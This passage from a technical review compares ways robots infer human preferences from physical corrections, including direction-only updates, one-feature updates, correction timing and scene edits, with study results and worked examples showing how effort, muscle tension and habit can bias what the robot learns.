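Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, R is its reward, aₜ is the force of that correction, and K is the number of corrections so far. α gives earlier paths less influence, and γ is an effort penalty like λ. For each candidate set of weights, the software compares the person's score with the best score anyone with those weights could have achieved in K corrections. Someone who cared about the bag would still have had to disturb it briefly, so the first push no longer counts so heavily against weights that value the bag.

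Nine people each corrected the two arms in five episodes, and the software had to choose among three possible rewards.

| What the software learned from | Correct choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 37 |
| Each correction independently | 14 |
| Only the final path | 24 |

Guessing would have given 15, so treating the pushes as independent was no better than chance. But the experimenters designed the task so that a single push could not convey the goal. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, using only the final path worked about as well as using the sequence.

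This method depends on effort more than Losey and colleagues' rule does, because the comparison with the best possible score restores the effort term that their shortcut removed. For a single push, the most probable weight is θ = 2γd, the earlier equation with γ in place of λ, so the estimate is just as sensitive to the designer's choice of penalty. The participants had also been told to minimize their effort, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people don't.

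The method also does not account for habit. It links pushes that serve a common plan, but if someone repeats a push only because they have just made it, the method still treats it as deliberate.

### Crediting a single feature

Losey and colleagues' rule changes the weight on every feature that a push affects. As a simple remedy, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed updating only the feature that changed most (*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, 2018). Ngui and colleagues report that this reduced unintended learning.

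Suppose a push changes the feature for low carrying by 0.2 and the feature for sideways position by 0.05. With α at 0.5, the ordinary rule adds 0.1 to the first feature's weight and 0.025 to the second's. The one-feature version adds only the 0.1 to the first.

The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time and that the intended feature changes most, rather than that they intend every change they cause. The feature it infers can therefore depend on the units. If a designer measures height in metres and tilt in degrees, a small accidental tilt will outweigh a large deliberate change in height unless the software first puts the features on a common scale.

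Small habitual biases do no harm under the one-feature rule, but large ones can do more harm than under the ordinary rule. Tsay and colleagues' results suggest that after a run of sideways corrections, a few hurried pushes would go almost entirely sideways. The ordinary rule would still learn a little about height from such a push, while the one-feature rule would learn only a preference that the person doesn't have.

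### Ignoring how hard the person pushed

As the robot's path gets closer to the right one, the person has to choose the size of a push more carefully, because a push that is too large can make the path worse. Suppose the mug is 2 centimetres too high and the person dislikes errors above and below the best height equally. Lowering the path by 1 or 3 centimetres improves it, but lowering it by 5 centimetres makes it worse.

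Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, avoid this by using only the direction. They assume that a small change in that direction would improve the motion:

−∇J · a > 0

J is the cost of the robot's current motion under the person's true weights, ∇J is its slope, and a is the correction. Half of all possible pushes satisfy this condition, however close the robot is to the desired motion.

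Each correction rules out some of the weights the person might have. If the only weight is on height and lies between 0 and 8, the robot tries 4. The person pushes the mug down, so the weight must be above 4, and the robot tries 6. The person then pushes the mug up, which leaves the range from 4 to 6. With several weights, each correction cuts the remaining region with a flat boundary, and the robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside what is left. For r weights, where r is at least two, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

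Seventeen people tried the method in two computer games, teaching a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle in one and a simulated drone to fly through a gate in the other. Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with the update that Losey and colleagues use, which also depends on the size of a correction.

| Game | Measure | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
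| Arm | Successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm | Corrections in a successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone | Successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone | Corrections in a successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

These differences are large, but participants made corrections by holding down keys on a keyboard, with longer presses producing larger corrections up to a limit. This is an unfamiliar way to express size and gives no feeling of resistance, so people might control the size of a real push better. The games also counted any motion that avoided the obstacle or passed through the gate as a success, so a method could succeed without accurate weights.

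For physical pushes, the main benefit is that several errors in force no longer affect what the robot learns. It learns the same thing from a push of 5 newtons as from one of 50, and from a relaxed hand as from a tense one, provided that the direction is the same. But tension can change the direction. If a person pushes down with 20 newtons while their hand resists the arm's sideways motion, 2 newtons of resistance turn the push by 6 degrees and 6 newtons turn it by 17.

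False corrections become more serious when a robot uses only the direction of a force. It would treat the weight of a tired arm resting on it as a deliberate request to go lower. The designer could make it ignore forces below some threshold, but the method would then depend on the size of the force again.

A push in the wrong direction can also permanently rule out the true weight. In the guessing game, suppose the true weight is 4.5 and the person pushes down at the second step when they should have pushed up. The robot keeps only the range from 6 to 8, and no later correction can bring 4.5 back. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each cut, which protects against random mistakes but not against a mistake that people make every time.

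### Learning from the corrected motion

Other methods use only the motion that a person's force produces as evidence, not the force itself. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, generate many slightly altered versions of the person's motion and train a group of neural networks to give the unaltered motion a higher reward. The designer doesn't have to supply a list of features, so the robot can learn a task that nobody anticipated. In simulations and a user study, Mehta and Losey found that this was more accurate than existing methods, particularly for new or unexpected tasks.

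This method drops both the effort penalty and the known features, but in one respect it assumes more about people than Losey and O'Malley's, which requires only that the corrected path be better than the robot's plan. For example, a person might lower the mug by 10 centimetres and, out of habit, move it 1 centimetre to the left. The new path is better than the plan, but the person would be just as happy with the altered version that goes down 10 centimetres without moving left. The training treats that version as worse, so the robot can wrongly learn that the person prefers the left.

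Wang compares the corrected motion with the motion it replaced, and also uses what the robot did before the person stepped in. The 876 corrections come from the shape-sorting study, and all began within the first 90% of the planned path, so that there was enough motion on both sides to compare.

For the part after the correction, the software can compare the two paths as wholes or at 30 matched points. For the part before it, Wang tried assuming either that the motion looks worse and worse to the person until they intervene, or that it looks better for a while and then worse. Each assumption gives a set of comparisons between neighbouring moments, and the software learns a value function that agrees with as many of them as possible.

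Wang tested how well the result could infer where the person wanted the shape to go and predict how long it would be before they stepped in. The first column of numbers below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred goal and the true one, where zero is a perfect match.

| Comparisons used | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path against the planned path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
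| The two paths point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise and then decline before the correction | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The corrected motion was a better guide to the goal than the motion before it, but a worse guide to timing. A model that combined the point-by-point comparison with the steady decline did well on both, though not significantly better than the stronger of those two components on either. It did about as well with people whose corrections were not used to train it. This is encouraging for household robots, which would have to start with little or no data about their owners.

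The good results needed a flexible value function. With a weighted sum of features, such as θ·φ, the point-by-point comparison's goal error rose from 0.07 to 1.57. Wang also gave the software the true goals during training, so a robot would need a set of corrections whose goals someone had already recorded. The experiment does not show that comparisons alone are enough. The learned value function has not yet controlled a robot, so nobody knows whether it would reduce how many corrections people have to make.

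### Learning from when people step in

A robot could respond sooner if it could guess a person's goal as soon as they took hold of it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses the moment of intervention to infer the goal. If a robot carrying a shape veers right, the motion looks wrong early on when the correct hole is on the left, but fine when it is on the right. An early intervention is therefore evidence for the left-hand hole, even before the person has moved the arm.

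The software calculates seven features of the robot's motion for each possible goal, including how directly the arm heads for it, how efficient the path is, and how clearly the motion shows where it is going. A neural network turns their history into the probability that a person with that goal would step in at each moment. A separate model predicts where the person will let go, from the place where they took hold of the robot's gripper and the initial velocity. The two are then combined:

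P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)⁰·⁸ × P(first movement | goal)⁰·²

Suppose the timing is four times as likely if the goal is the left-hand hole, while the first movement is twice as likely if the goal is the right-hand hole. With weights of 0.8 on the timing and 0.2 on the first movement, the ratio is 4⁰·⁸ × 0.5⁰·², or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the left-hand hole, which therefore has a probability of 73%.

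The combined model inferred the goal better than timing or first movement alone when the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the path. With those corrections included, it did worse than first movement alone, because people who step in late usually take hold of the robot close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once people had let go, since they mostly released the gripper very near the right place.

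The seven features predicted interventions better than a Boltzmann-style measure of how efficient the path was. This counts against the idea that people step in only because the robot's path is inefficient. Neither model included the effort of stepping in, so the comparison doesn't test whether people minimize their own effort.

The timing of a correction depends on what the person expects from the robot, though not on how hard or how steadily they push. In the shape-sorting study, when the robot's motion was predictable or legible, people stepped in sooner if the robot was more competent. A model trained on people watching a poor robot could therefore make wrong inferences about people watching a good one.

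### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Pushing a robot changes several features at once, so Ngui and colleagues propose having the robot repeat the same path while the person moves the objects in virtual or augmented reality until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, they were probably worried about the laptop.

The software trains a network on traces, which are movements from a bad arrangement to a good one. The network learns to produce a number that falls steadily along each trace. In the version that worked best on edits, the network's input is the position of the robot's hand relative to each object. Sliding the laptop 10 centimetres to the left then has the same effect on the input as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right, except that the hand's position relative to the other objects stays the same.

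One test placed an irrelevant cup beside a relevant laptop. When the traces came from moving the robot, every model learned to avoid the places where both objects had been. When they came from moving the laptop, this version of the network learned nearly the right answer. Two alternatives that inferred the relations between objects on their own learned to avoid too wide an area, and an earlier method with less information about the scene could not link the problem to the laptop.

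The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so the tests show what the software can learn from well-chosen edits, not what people would do. People might move whichever object is easiest to reach, or move two objects when only one matters. An edit also changes the distances between objects, so someone who moves a laptop might want it away from the cup rather than the robot.

Since the person never pushes the robot, muscle tension and unsteady force have no direct effect. Effort could still matter, however. Ngui and colleagues suggest that when a person stops editing a path as soon as it becomes barely acceptable, the edit could show how much a preference is worth relative to the effort of moving. Inferring a reward weight from this would again require knowing that effort.

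### Variability, co-contraction and habit compared

The table applies the motor control findings to each method. Except for signal-dependent noise, which the first method models directly, the entries are predictions based on how the methods work, because the experiments did not vary people's steadiness, tension or habits.

| Method | Error that grows with force | Co-contraction | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
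| Fitting costs and noise | Modelled | Missed, because only the net command counts | Mistaken for a cost |
| Sequences of corrections | Not modelled | Extra force can look like a stronger preference | Repeated pushes look deliberate |
| One feature at a time | Small stray changes ignored | Slight sideways resistance ignored | Small biases ignored, large ones learned |
| Direction only | Harmless unless it reverses the push | Harmless unless it turns the push | Shifts the robot's guess |
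| Nearby alternatives | Looks intended in a single correction, but can average out | Matters only if it changes the motion | Learned as a preference |
| Motion before and after | Matters only if it changes the motion | Matters only if it changes the motion | Can affect the path and the timing |
| Timing | Little effect | Little effect | Depends on past experience with the robot |
| Edits to the scene | Replaced by errors in placing objects | No direct effect | May affect which objects people move |

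Several of these methods could use Bobu and colleagues' β̂ to make the robot cautious about pushes it can't explain, but that would bring back the comparison with the smallest push. Muscle recordings would most help the methods that use the size of a force.

### Are weaker assumptions safer?

One drawback of the methods in the table that assume less is that the robot learns less from each correction, so the method that assumes least is not always the best choice. In the guessing game, the weight on height began somewhere between 0 and 8. A robot that knew λ exactly could calculate the weight from one noiseless push with θ = 2λd. A robot that uses only the push's direction halves the range with each correction, so it needs seven corrections to narrow the range to less than 0.1.

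The advantage disappears quickly if λ, the penalty on effort, is uncertain. Suppose the robot infers a weight of 2, but its λ could be too large or too small by up to a factor of two. The true weight could then be anywhere from 1 to 4, a range of 3 units. If the robot used only the direction of each push, two corrections would leave a range of 2 units. With this much uncertainty, it is better to ignore the size of the push, as long as the person is willing to correct the robot twice.

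More weights require more corrections. For four weights between 0 and 5, Jin and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 55 corrections to shrink the region of possible weights to the volume of a cube 0.2 wide. For five weights between 0 and 4, the maximum is 83. Their participants needed only three or four corrections because the robot's motion became good enough long before the weights were accurate. A person who stops at that point has decided that the remaining error isn't worth another push, so effort limits how much the robot can learn even though the method has no effort term.

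Weaker assumptions also do not remove a consistent bias. The person in the earlier example cares only about height, but their pushes scatter by 20 degrees around a direction that leans 10 degrees to the left. The table shows what three methods would typically infer after 100 corrections, with straight down as 0 degrees. The last column is for a different person, who has no bias and wants the mug to move down and to the left, at 30 degrees.

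| Assumption | Wants 0°, leans 10° | Wants 30°, no lean |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes scatter by 20° around the intended direction | 10° (range 6° to 14°) | 30° (range 26° to 34°) |
| Each corrected path is better than the plan | 10° (range −30° to 50°) | 30° (range −10° to 70°) |
| People correct one feature at a time | About 2° | About 15° |

The weak assumption in the middle row gives the same wrong best guess as the stronger one above it, but its range still includes the true direction, so the robot has a reason to ask a question or act cautiously. However, that range is 80 degrees wide even after 100 corrections. For the person without a bias, all the extra uncertainty is unnecessary.

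The one-feature method has the smallest error for the person who leans and the largest for the person who wants two things at once. It assumes that each push is meant to correct one feature, so its accuracy depends on whether that is true of the person pushing.

If the first person leans by 30 degrees instead of 10, the robot can't tell from more pushes of the same kind which of the two people it is dealing with. A practice task with a stated goal could distinguish them, because it would reveal the lean directly. Having the person edit the scene might also work, if the habit affects how they push a robot but not where they place objects.

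It would also help to run methods with and without an effort term on the same physical corrections. The shape-sorting recordings suit this comparison because they include the robot's joint torques and the correct goal for each trial. If the effort term made the inferred goals more accurate for people whose corrections were not used to set λ, it would be worth keeping for that task, even if those people were not minimizing effort.
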